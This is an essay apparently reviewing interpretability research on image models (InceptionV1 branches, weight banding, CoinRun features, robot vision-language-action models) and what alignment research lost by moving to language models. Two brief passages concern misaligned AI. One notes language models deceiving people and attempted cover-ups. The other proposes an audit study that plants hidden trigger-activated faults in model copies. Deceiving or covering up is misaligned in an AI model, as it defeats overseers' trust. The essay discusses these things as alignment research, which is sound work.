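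Brokman and Gilboa trained 16 such branches together on CIFAR-10. Some became important for particular classes and others contributed almost nothing. One branch's most confident predictions were for close-ups of animal heads, and another's were for whole bodies. Branches can therefore specialise without any difference in filter size. But InceptionV1 stacks its branches' outputs instead of adding them, and the equation doesn't predict which features will end up together.

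Networks without a ReLU are simple enough to analyze exactly, and studying them partly answers another of Olah's questions from 2020, how features evolve during training. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes two pathways that can both carry the same feature. If one pathway has a deficit early in training, the other learns more of the feature, and the imbalance is larger in deeper networks. Small early differences might likewise determine which branch learns the curve features.

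The outcome also depends on the training step size. Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that the loss rises more steeply around a solution that keeps a feature in one pathway than around one that spreads it over several. For a feature of strength 1 in a four-layer network, the steepness, measured by the largest second derivative of the loss, is 4 with one pathway and about 2.8 with two equal ones. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the step size is below 2 divided by this number. The limits are therefore 0.5 and 0.71, so training with a step size of 0.6 cannot settle on the single-pathway solution. In Kim and Lee's networks, features first concentrated in one pathway and later spread out again.

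InceptionV1's branches were still specialised when training ended. Either its training steps were too small for this effect, or something the linear models lack, such as the ReLU or the unequal filters, kept the branches specialised.

### Branches in the later layers

The 2021 article said little about InceptionV1's later layers, where polysemantic neurons make it hard to sort features into types. In preliminary tests with sparse autoencoders, Gorton found that features in mixed4e were about as concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch as those in mixed3b, while most features in mixed5b were more spread out. Gorton suggested that superposition might have hidden some specialisation from the original group.

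*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) followed this up in layers mixed4a to mixed4e. Bozoukov trained a k-sparse (top-K) autoencoder with k = 32 on each whole layer, then measured how much of each feature's direction lay in a given branch.

| Layer | Branch | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | 5 × 5 | complex geometric shapes, as the 2021 article had suggested |
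| mixed4b | 5 × 5 | animals in a particular pose or position, such as facing left |
| mixed4c | 5 × 5 | a mixture of poses and general animal features |
| mixed4d | 5 × 5 | animal parts and particular species |
| mixed4d | 1 × 1 | colours |
| mixed4e | 5 × 5 | particular species |

Branches of the same size seem to hold similar features from one layer to the next. Bozoukov traced a circuit through these branches, from animals facing left and right in mixed4b to animal faces in mixed4c, then to white fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

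The numbers are less convincing than the examples. Bozoukov counts the animal-face feature as specialised because about 40% of its norm, or length, lies in the 5 × 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. If the 40% is a ratio of lengths, the figure for a random direction would already be about 35%, the square root of 64/512. If it is a ratio of squared lengths, the figure for a random direction would be 12.5%, and the result would be impressive. Bozoukov doesn't say which ratio it is, and gives examples instead of a count of every feature type in every branch.

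The study's conclusion also mentions "cross layer superposition", meaning features spread over several layers, but none of its experiments test for this. Each autoencoder was trained on only one layer, and similar features in neighbouring layers could be copies that the network passes along.

Transformers have no branches of this kind, but they may still contain separate pathways. *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering* (2023) looks for them by clustering a transformer's attention vectors across all its layers at once. The title refers to two streams in the brain's visual system, one for identifying objects and one for locating them. Two neuroscientists also drew a comparison to these streams in their comment on *Branch Specialization*.

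### Horizontal bands in the last layer

Ludwig Schubert of the Circuits group discovered weight banding by accident and took it for a bug. A filter in InceptionV1's last layer has weights for hundreds of input channels, too many to view at once, so the researchers used matrix factorisation to reduce the channels to three groups and showed each group as a colour. Almost every filter in the layer appeared as horizontal stripes, unlike filters elsewhere in the network. The stripes mean that a neuron treats its inputs differently depending on their vertical position, but not their horizontal position.

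*Weight Banding* attributes the stripes to global average pooling, a step after the last convolution that replaces each channel's 7 × 7 grid with its average. The average records how much of something is in the image but not where it is. For example, one image might have three rows, with blue at the top, grey in the middle and green at the bottom, and a second image might have the same rows in reverse order. Blue and green each have an average of 1/3 in both images. A neuron that responds only when blue is in the row above it and green is in the row below will fire in the first image but not the second, so its average preserves information about the vertical order. The neuron's response doesn't depend on the column, so its weights can be the same across each row.

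The group tested this by training a simplified network in several versions, and then repeated two of the changes on well-known networks.

| Change | Bands in the last layer |
|---|---|
| None | horizontal |
| Rotate all training images by 90° | vertical |
| Remove global average pooling | none |
| Average each row but keep the rows separate | none, but bands are clear in the layer before |
| Remove the final pooling from InceptionV1 or ResNet50 | none |
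| Remove the final pooling from VGG19 | horizontal |

The rotated images rule out a bug and show that the bands come from the photographs, in which up and down differ more than left and right. Removing the pooling gives the best evidence for the explanation, but the last step of the simplified network then needs 49 times as many weights, about 25 million instead of half a million, and the network overfitted. The result for separate rows surprised the group, since a network that keeps its rows should be less likely to form bands in any layer. Pooling evidently promotes banding, but it can't be the whole cause, because VGG19 is a plain exception.

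*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) provides separate support for one premise of the explanation by showing that position information can survive global average pooling because networks encode it in the choice of channel. For example, one channel might respond to blue at the top of an image and another to blue at the bottom. Averaging each channel separately keeps the two apart. Shuffling the channels made it harder for a network to encode position.

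No direct follow-up to *Weight Banding* appears to have been published. The paper leaves open whether the bands help or hurt a network, because channels that track vertical position might otherwise represent something else. Researchers could easily test whether InceptionV1 relies on the bands by replacing the rows of each filter with their average, which erases the bands, and checking whether accuracy falls mostly on classes that depend on layout.

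### Rotated, recoloured and mirrored copies

Biologists use "motif" for a wiring pattern that recurs in many biological networks. Understanding a motif makes every circuit that contains it easier to understand. Olah and colleagues named three motifs in InceptionV1: superposition, equivariance and "unioning over cases".

The curve detectors are equivariant to rotation, but Olah and colleagues also found other kinds of equivariance, including circle detectors of many sizes, mostly in different layers, and neurons that detect the same colour pattern in different hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common. This fits the lesson of the rotated photographs, because an edge can point in any direction but dogs are seldom upside down. The group also extended the idea to dog heads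 with short and long snouts, although no simple change to the image turns one into the other.

The weights have the same symmetry. If a and b are the orientations of an earlier and a later neuron, then turning both by the same angle θ leaves the connection unchanged, apart from rotating its spatial pattern:

W(a → b) = W(a + θ → b + θ)

Two families of ten neurons have 100 connections between them, but this symmetry leaves only ten different patterns to understand. Hue works similarly. A neuron for one hue excites the later neuron for the same hue, inhibits those for slightly different hues and has almost no effect on the rest.

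The group tested its account of these families by training a new network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design and the other half were invariant to rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, the new network should learn them too, and it did learn curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. The group identified these by eye and called the network's accuracy "abysmal", but the result still counts as evidence because the prediction could have failed.

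Families are laborious to find by hand, and some members are slightly irregular. Gorton used the group crosscoder to automate the search in mixed3b, counting two features as related if some rotation or reflection made their directions similar. The resulting groups matched many of the families the Circuits group had proposed. Gorton also found order within the families, such as a gradual range from rounded to angular shapes among the divot and corner detectors.

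This is a systematic catalogue of one motif in one layer. Olah explained in 2020 why a general catalogue is harder to make. Biologists find motifs by counting small wiring patterns in sparse networks, where most pairs of parts have no connection. In a dense layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so all the wiring diagrams are the same and only the weights differ. Researchers have to decide which weights are large enough to count as connections, and that choice may change the list of motifs.

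### Separate cases, then a union

The dog-head circuit detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combines them. The second layer of InceptionV1 does something similar when it adds Gabor filters of opposite sign, so the pattern also occurs in simpler features.

The inhibition between the two pathways makes the dog circuit more than a simple sum. If L and R measure the evidence for a head facing left and a head facing right, an idealised version computes

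ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

A clear head facing either way gives 1. A jumble of snouts and eyes that fits both directions equally well gives 1 − 1 = 0 in each pathway, so the detector does not activate, whereas a plain sum would give 2. Olah and colleagues noted that this resembles the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The real circuit is less strict, because some eyes, snouts and fur also influence the final detectors while bypassing both pathways.

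### When meaningful features form

Motifs are of little use if the features they connect mean nothing to people. In 2020 Olah thought most features in networks trained to play Atari games were like this, unlike those in image classifiers. Uber had already described some exceptions, the "self-detecting neurons" in an agent for the game Seaquest.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues proposed a reason for the difference in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They studied an agent for CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and saws to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random from the same set of objects. Only the third of the network's five convolutional layers had many features that people could easily interpret, and those features detected objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised small arrangements of coloured pixels, and later layers responded to mixtures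 that were hard to decipher.

The game randomises objects from level to level, but it draws them in only a few ways and its rules never change. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. An agent trained on few game levels can memorise them, but one trained on many does better by learning to recognise a saw wherever it appears.

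To test this, they varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two agents at each value. Two researchers then judged eight features per agent. The table shows averages of their published figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
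| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The overall trend supports the hypothesis, but the share of new levels completed and the share of interpretable features don't rise in step. Agents trained on 3,000 levels already completed 90% of new ones, although the judges found only about a third of their features interpretable. The ratings were also rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Neither researcher was fully blind to the number of training levels, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

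They had better evidence that the readable features mattered to the agent. Editing the weights to remove the saw feature raised the share of levels that ended in a saw collision from 0.4% to 12.8%, and hardly changed other failures. Making the saws invisible to the unedited agent raised that share to 32.2%, so the edited agent must have had other ways to detect saws, which the readable features did not reveal.

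Feature visualization produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The researchers tried to fix this by randomising the game's artwork, which should have helped if visual variety were enough. It made no noticeable difference, perhaps because an agent could still win by spotting a few informative pixels. The hypothesis may therefore need to include the variety a task forces a network to handle, not just the variety in its images.

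No one appears to have published a direct test of the hypothesis beyond CoinRun. Hilton and colleagues also asked whether hard-to-interpret features persist in networks trained on diverse data, and whether they are related to the non-robust features behind adversarial examples. ImageNet is far more varied than CoinRun, but it may still lack diversity at some levels of abstraction. A classifier trained on it could have memorised shortcuts at those levels, and these would not appear in any catalogue of readable neurons.

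## What the move cost alignment research and what it gained

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Olah's group had kept working on image models, so any estimate of what alignment research lost depends on the alternative history one assumes. In a modest version, the group stays with InceptionV1 and everyone who joined the field later still chooses language models. About ten people were researching circuits in 2020, so six more years would have given vision roughly 60 researcher-years. In a more ambitious version, the newcomers study images too. But many of them joined because they feared what language models might do, so a field devoted to image classifiers would probably have attracted far fewer people.

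### Models and robots that take in images

In March 2024, Joseph, in collaboration with Nanda, published *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, which introduced Prisma, a software library for studying vision transformers and CLIP. Joseph argued that interpretability had to keep pace with multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text. To show what was lost in the move to language, the argument needs four premises.

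1. The AI systems that matter most for safety take in images, and some of them control robots.
2. Some of their dangerous failures depend on how they process images.
3. Methods that researchers have tested only on text may miss those failures.
4. If more researchers had kept working on vision, better methods would now exist.

The first premise is not in dispute. In support of the second, Rudman's *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a failure in models that join a vision encoder to a language model. The encoders placed geometrically different shapes in the same region of their representation space, and the models scored close to zero on a test using abstract shapes with different numbers of sides. If an encoder gives a pentagon and a hexagon nearly the same vector, the language layers receive nearly the same input for both. A researcher who studied only those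 layers would see the model processing "hexagon" and no sign of a mistake. Newer models may count sides better, but any information that an encoder loses will be equally hard to detect from the language layers alone.

In support of the third premise, Joseph compared vision interpretability to language interpretability "in a fun-house mirror". Each token in a language model can use information only from earlier tokens, whereas each patch in a standard vision transformer can use information from every other patch. Researchers therefore can't rely on the order of the patches to tell which way information flows, and it is unclear what an induction head would be in a vision model.

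A vision transformer also has no vocabulary. Researchers often apply a language model's final step to an intermediate layer to see which word the model ranks highest at that point, a technique called the logit lens. Joseph tried this on single image patches, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes in place of words. In a photograph of a cat in a toilet, the lens labelled the cat patches "cat" and the toilet patches "toilet", although the model had been trained to give only one label for the whole image. But it labelled the middle of a green apple "bagel". And a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent yellow, a wing, a goldfinch or a bird, and the 1,000 classes aren't enough to tell which.

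Newer evidence comes from robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 moments from recorded robot tasks. They altered the instructions, for example by using a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the text, and measured how each layer in the part of the model that produces movements responded.

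Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and much less to absent objects. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. That is undesirable in a robot, but it may only mean that the test scenes were simple enough for a model to guess the task from the picture. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every output with the original demonstration, which measures whether the words influenced the movement but not whether the model understood them.

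Their result about methods bears more directly on the third premise. They measured each layer's effect on the loss by activation patching between runs with the original and altered instructions. They also estimated it with attribution patching, a faster method that multiplies the difference in activations by the gradient. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.95 in GR00T but 0.09 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

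For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate had the wrong sign in several layers. This can happen when the loss is a curved function of the activation. Suppose raising an activation by *a* changes the loss by 0.1*a* − *a*². The gradient at the start is 0.1, so the estimate for a rise of 1 is +0.1, but the true change is −0.9. Someone who checked the shortcut on GR00T and then trusted it on π0.5 could have badly misjudged which layers mattered.

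Wulff and Cangelosi also cite a study of five such models by Grant and colleagues, who found that averaging activations over all token positions destroyed information the robot needed to act. The standard measure of reconstruction quality stayed high, so it did not reveal the loss.

These are good reasons to check a method on every new kind of model, but they don't show that images were the problem. Wulff and Cangelosi altered only text, and the shortcut worked in one model that takes in images but failed in another. The difference could come from how each model feeds its instruction into the part that produces movements.

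### The fusion-plant reply

One commenter on Joseph's post agreed that vision was a reasonable way to diversify research but objected to calling it crucial. The commenter compared it to fusion power. The world will eventually need fusion plants in many countries, but research can still concentrate on building one in the United States, because the main obstacle is making fusion work at all. The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. Joseph mostly agreed and said the objection might change how the project was presented.

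The analogy holds only if the same principles apply everywhere, which is partly true for vision-language models. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that language-model features come to represent visual information in the middle and late layers, while the early layers match the vision encoder's output less well. If so, a dictionary of features learned from text would also be useful for images, but only from about halfway through the model.

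Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) went further in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* and transferred a whole method. They trained transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and traced how features influenced one another as the model produced an answer. One of the circuits they found was behind the model's association between Mars and a space shuttle, and changing features in the circuits changed the output. Features that combined visual and semantic content appeared only in the higher layers, which fits the result about language-model features.

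Yang and colleagues still found the transfer "far more challenging than we thought". The model cuts an image into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens, an average of 16 patches per token. Researchers can read the word "otter" when a feature is active on it, but when a feature is active on an image token, they first have to find out what the token contains. To do this, Yang and colleagues mapped the vision encoder's attention and relied on human experts to interpret the maps.

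A model can also represent visual concepts when it works only with text. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes Anthropic's finding that one feature is active on the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, on eyes in SVG code (a text format for drawings) and on eyes in prose. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that concepts carry over, but all three inputs are text, so it isn't evidence about vision encoders.

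The reply therefore works fairly well for the later layers of a vision-language model and badly for the encoder. Even so, the fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. The 2026 studies took nearly all their methods from research on language models, and six more years of studying InceptionV1, which has no attention heads, would not obviously have produced better ones. The lack of tested methods for images mostly results from the years after 2021, when vision transformers and CLIP were available but few people in the field chose to study them.

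### Test cases with a known answer

Another commenter on Joseph's post argued that some lessons about networks in general may be easier to learn from images. An image autoencoder should output the image it received, so researchers know the ideal output exactly. Some networks store a three-dimensional scene in their weights, and researchers can build such a scene in modelling software and check any output against it. Nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word in a sentence. Image generators are also much smaller than comparably impressive language models, so there is less to interpret.

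Because a curve's orientation is an angle, a researcher knows in advance that the network's responses should form a closed loop, and can use a program to draw the curve at every degree. The days of the week also form a cycle, but text has names for only seven points in it, and a researcher who wants the points in between has to use phrases such as "midnight on Tuesday".

According to this argument, researchers who kept working with such cases would have noticed sooner that a continuous quantity fits badly into a list of separate directions. They might then have put less effort into sparse autoencoders, which assume such a list.

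The history of the curve detectors is evidence against this. In 2020, the Circuits group plotted the ten neurons' responses as petals around a circle but still described features as directions. Language researchers reached the same problem without drawing on the curve research. Olah was discussing how to recognise a circular feature in a language model by July 2024, about two years before Fel and colleagues found a single block for curves in InceptionV1, and another group later found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. Assuming that features are directions also did little harm before sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023. If the move delayed this insight at all, the delay probably mattered for about a year.

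The commenter also argued, more convincingly, that language comes with names for things, which tempts researchers to look only for features that already have names. The commenter invented the word "frobnoloid" for a category that is useful to a model but that people have never named, and expected language models to contain many of them. People have far fewer existing concepts for what an image generator does, so researchers who study one have to deal with unnamed features from the start.

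Joseph went further and suggested that language might be the special case and other kinds of data the general one. Wine tasters and make-up artists have had to invent words for distinctions that most people never notice. Similarly, a model trained on images without captions, such as DINO, may make distinctions that nobody has words for. Joseph described these ideas as intuitions that still needed formalising.

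There is a little evidence on whether training with language makes a vision model easier to understand. Joseph's post mentions an "unproven intuition" that CLIP should be more interpretable than a transformer trained on class labels, because captions are more precise. The tests by Colin and colleagues don't support this, since CLIP did worse than the label-trained model of the same size and about as well as DINOv3, which learned without captions. A lack of language in training doesn't seem to be the main reason features are hard to understand. But participants had to locate or describe features that the researchers had already extracted, so the test could easily have missed a frobnoloid.

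### Whether the standard of evidence fell

The Circuits group spent months on ten neurons, while researchers now use software to label millions of features. Some people conclude that the field became less rigorous when it left vision. The move caused a loss of rigor only if the newer evidence is worse and the change of subject made it worse.

*Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, a later post by Joseph, gives the best examples of worse evidence. Joseph's team showed GPT-4 images in which a feature was active on leaves, and GPT-4 kept answering that the feature detected the frogs sitting on them. When the team covered the frogs, the model often lacked the context to give a sensible answer. Joseph also warned that a feature that is active on pictures of pie may have no influence on whether the model answers "pie", and that researchers can find out only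 by removing the feature. Claims about which layers are interpretable, or how interpretability changes with model size, often had "the epistemic status of folklore".

Other researchers had similar complaints. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant's opening position was that current work failed to explain much of what makes models perform well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists validating descriptions among the field's unsolved problems.

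But the frogs were in an image model, and Joseph's team ran into trouble because it had automated the labelling. Automation becomes unavoidable with large dictionaries. With the settings that Yang and colleagues report, each layer of Gemma 3 4B gets 64 × 2,560 = 163,840 features, or about 5.6 million over 34 layers. At five minutes per feature, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 230 years to look at them all. Researchers who had stayed with vision and adopted sparse autoencoders with dictionaries this large would also have had to automate the labelling.

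Comparing the ten best-studied neurons in vision with a typical feature in a language model is also unfair, because the Circuits group examined many other neurons only briefly. A typical automatic label today may come with a score for how well it predicts activations on new text, which the 2020 descriptions did not have. But the hand-written curve circuit is still a stricter test of an explanation than most research on language models has attempted, and it's reasonable to regret that so few people copied it.

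### What language models made it possible to study

InceptionV1 can't lie, even when it misclassifies a photograph, because it outputs only 1,000 class scores, makes no statements, and has no purpose that a false answer would serve. Perfect knowledge of its circuits would therefore not show how a network represents something it is trying to hide. The agent that Hilton and colleagues trained to play CoinRun has nobody to deceive either, though it is closer to a system that could deceive because it pursues a goal.

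Language models can deceive people, which worries alignment researchers more than most other failures do. If the field had spent the years since 2021 on image classifiers, it would have had to start learning about language models only after incidents like the attempted cover-ups that Lindsey described.

This gives researchers better access to the problem, but how much progress followed is disputed. In the comments on Joseph's post, one person offered in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as something interpretability had explained. Others were sceptical, and one replied that they were still confused even by induction heads, which are probably a large part of the explanation. The commenter who had made the fusion comparison thought that a field hoping to detect misalignment in future systems should already be able to beat other methods on similar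 problems. By that standard, mechanistic interpretability had achieved very little by 2024 in either vision or language.

The other gain is that methods developed on language models transferred to vision quickly and with few resources. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 about a year after Anthropic applied them to a small language model. Prisma is based on TransformerLens, Nanda's library for language models. Using Prisma, Joseph found one attention head in the second half of a vision transformer whose output could switch the model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* presents a tool for editing pictures by directly changing an image generator's sparse autoencoder features. Wulff and Cangelosi ran all their robot experiments on a single graphics processor.

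Many causal tests are harder to run on images than on text because they need two inputs that differ in only one respect. In text, a researcher can replace "left" with "right", but it is much harder to change one thing in a photograph without changing anything else. Rudman blames the slow progress on multimodal models on a lack of good methods for doing this, and has proposed a new one. Drawn curves avoid the problem, which is partly why the curve study was so thorough.

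### Nanda's list of image-model problems

In a series of posts that began in late 2022, Nanda proposed 200 concrete open problems (COP) in mechanistic interpretability (MI) for newcomers to the field. One post, *200 COP in MI*, covers image models. It shows what Nanda, who had worked on the first transformer circuits, still wanted to know about vision nearly two years after the Circuits thread ended.

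Nanda credited the vision results with helping to show that reverse-engineering a network was possible at all, and noted how few people had worked on them. The post has 18 problems:

| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Newer architectures | 3 | Which techniques still work on ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXt? |
| The Circuits thread | 6 | Can anyone hand-write other circuits, or add colour to the curve circuit? Do later layers have families like the curve detectors? |
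| CLIP and InceptionV1 | 6 | Can anyone rigorously reverse-engineer a circuit in CLIP? Do curve detectors form suddenly during training? |
| Image generators | 3 | Are there neurons for an artist's style? Do different circuits work at different noise levels? |

Nanda suggested applying causal scrubbing to the curve circuit. In this method, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if their explanation is correct, then check whether the network still behaves the same way. Redwood Research developed it after the Circuits thread had ended, giving the field a stricter test than the curve study used. Nanda expected that adapting it to images would take a lot of thought, again because precisely controlled images are hard to make.

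Nanda did not think the field had made a mistake. In the post, Nanda guessed that, other things being equal, an additional researcher should work on language models, because they were far more likely to be a core part of transformative AI. But Nanda also wanted a varied field and distrusted anyone's predictions about which architecture would matter. Nanda's reasons for studying image models were mostly questions about networks in general, such as how much work would be wasted if people stopped using transformers, and whether understanding one model makes the next one easier to understand. Researchers can't answer the first question by studying language models alone. Together with the 2024 post, the list suggests that Nanda thought most people should work on language, but that too few worked on vision.

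### How to measure the cost

Researchers could measure some of what alignment research lost in the move. To test whether methods developed on text miss failures that involve images, they could make 40 copies of a vision-language model and train a hidden fault into each one. A written phrase would trigger the fault in half the copies, and a visual pattern, such as a blue triangle on a wall, would trigger it in the rest. Both kinds of trigger would have to work equally reliably. One team of auditors would use only tools from language research, without knowing which copies had which kind of trigger. If it found 16 of the 20 written triggers but only 6 of the 20 visual ones, its tools would have a serious weakness with images. A second team would add tools developed on vision models. Its improvement over the first team matters more than the first team's score, because the move can have caused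 the weakness only if vision research offered a way to reduce it.

The supposed delay in discovering manifolds is easier to check. The Circuits group recorded how ten neurons responded as a curve rotated, and these responses trace a path through a ten-dimensional space. Principal component analysis, a standard method that predates neural networks, finds the directions in which data vary most. If it shows a clear loop in the 2020 recordings, the group already had the data and tools to discover manifolds, and continuing to work on vision would not have been enough.

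To compare standards of evidence, researchers could take 100 descriptions of neurons from the Circuits thread and 100 recent labels for features in language models. People or AI agents would use each description to predict activations on new inputs, including inputs that produce moderate activations. Some features are harder to describe than others, so the same people should also write careful new descriptions for both sets. The difference in accuracy between the original and new descriptions would show how much each group lost by working quickly.

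Nobody can count the discoveries that researchers missed by leaving vision models, but Cammarata's return to InceptionV1 gives a rough indication of how much they lost. If other groups confirm that flaws in the architecture made its late neurons unreadable, and that neurons in language models are also easier to describe than most researchers had assumed, then work on a 2014 image classifier will have corrected a belief that shaped five years of language-model research. That would be the best evidence yet that leaving vision set alignment research back. If the result holds only for the retrained classifier, the case for a large setback becomes much weaker.
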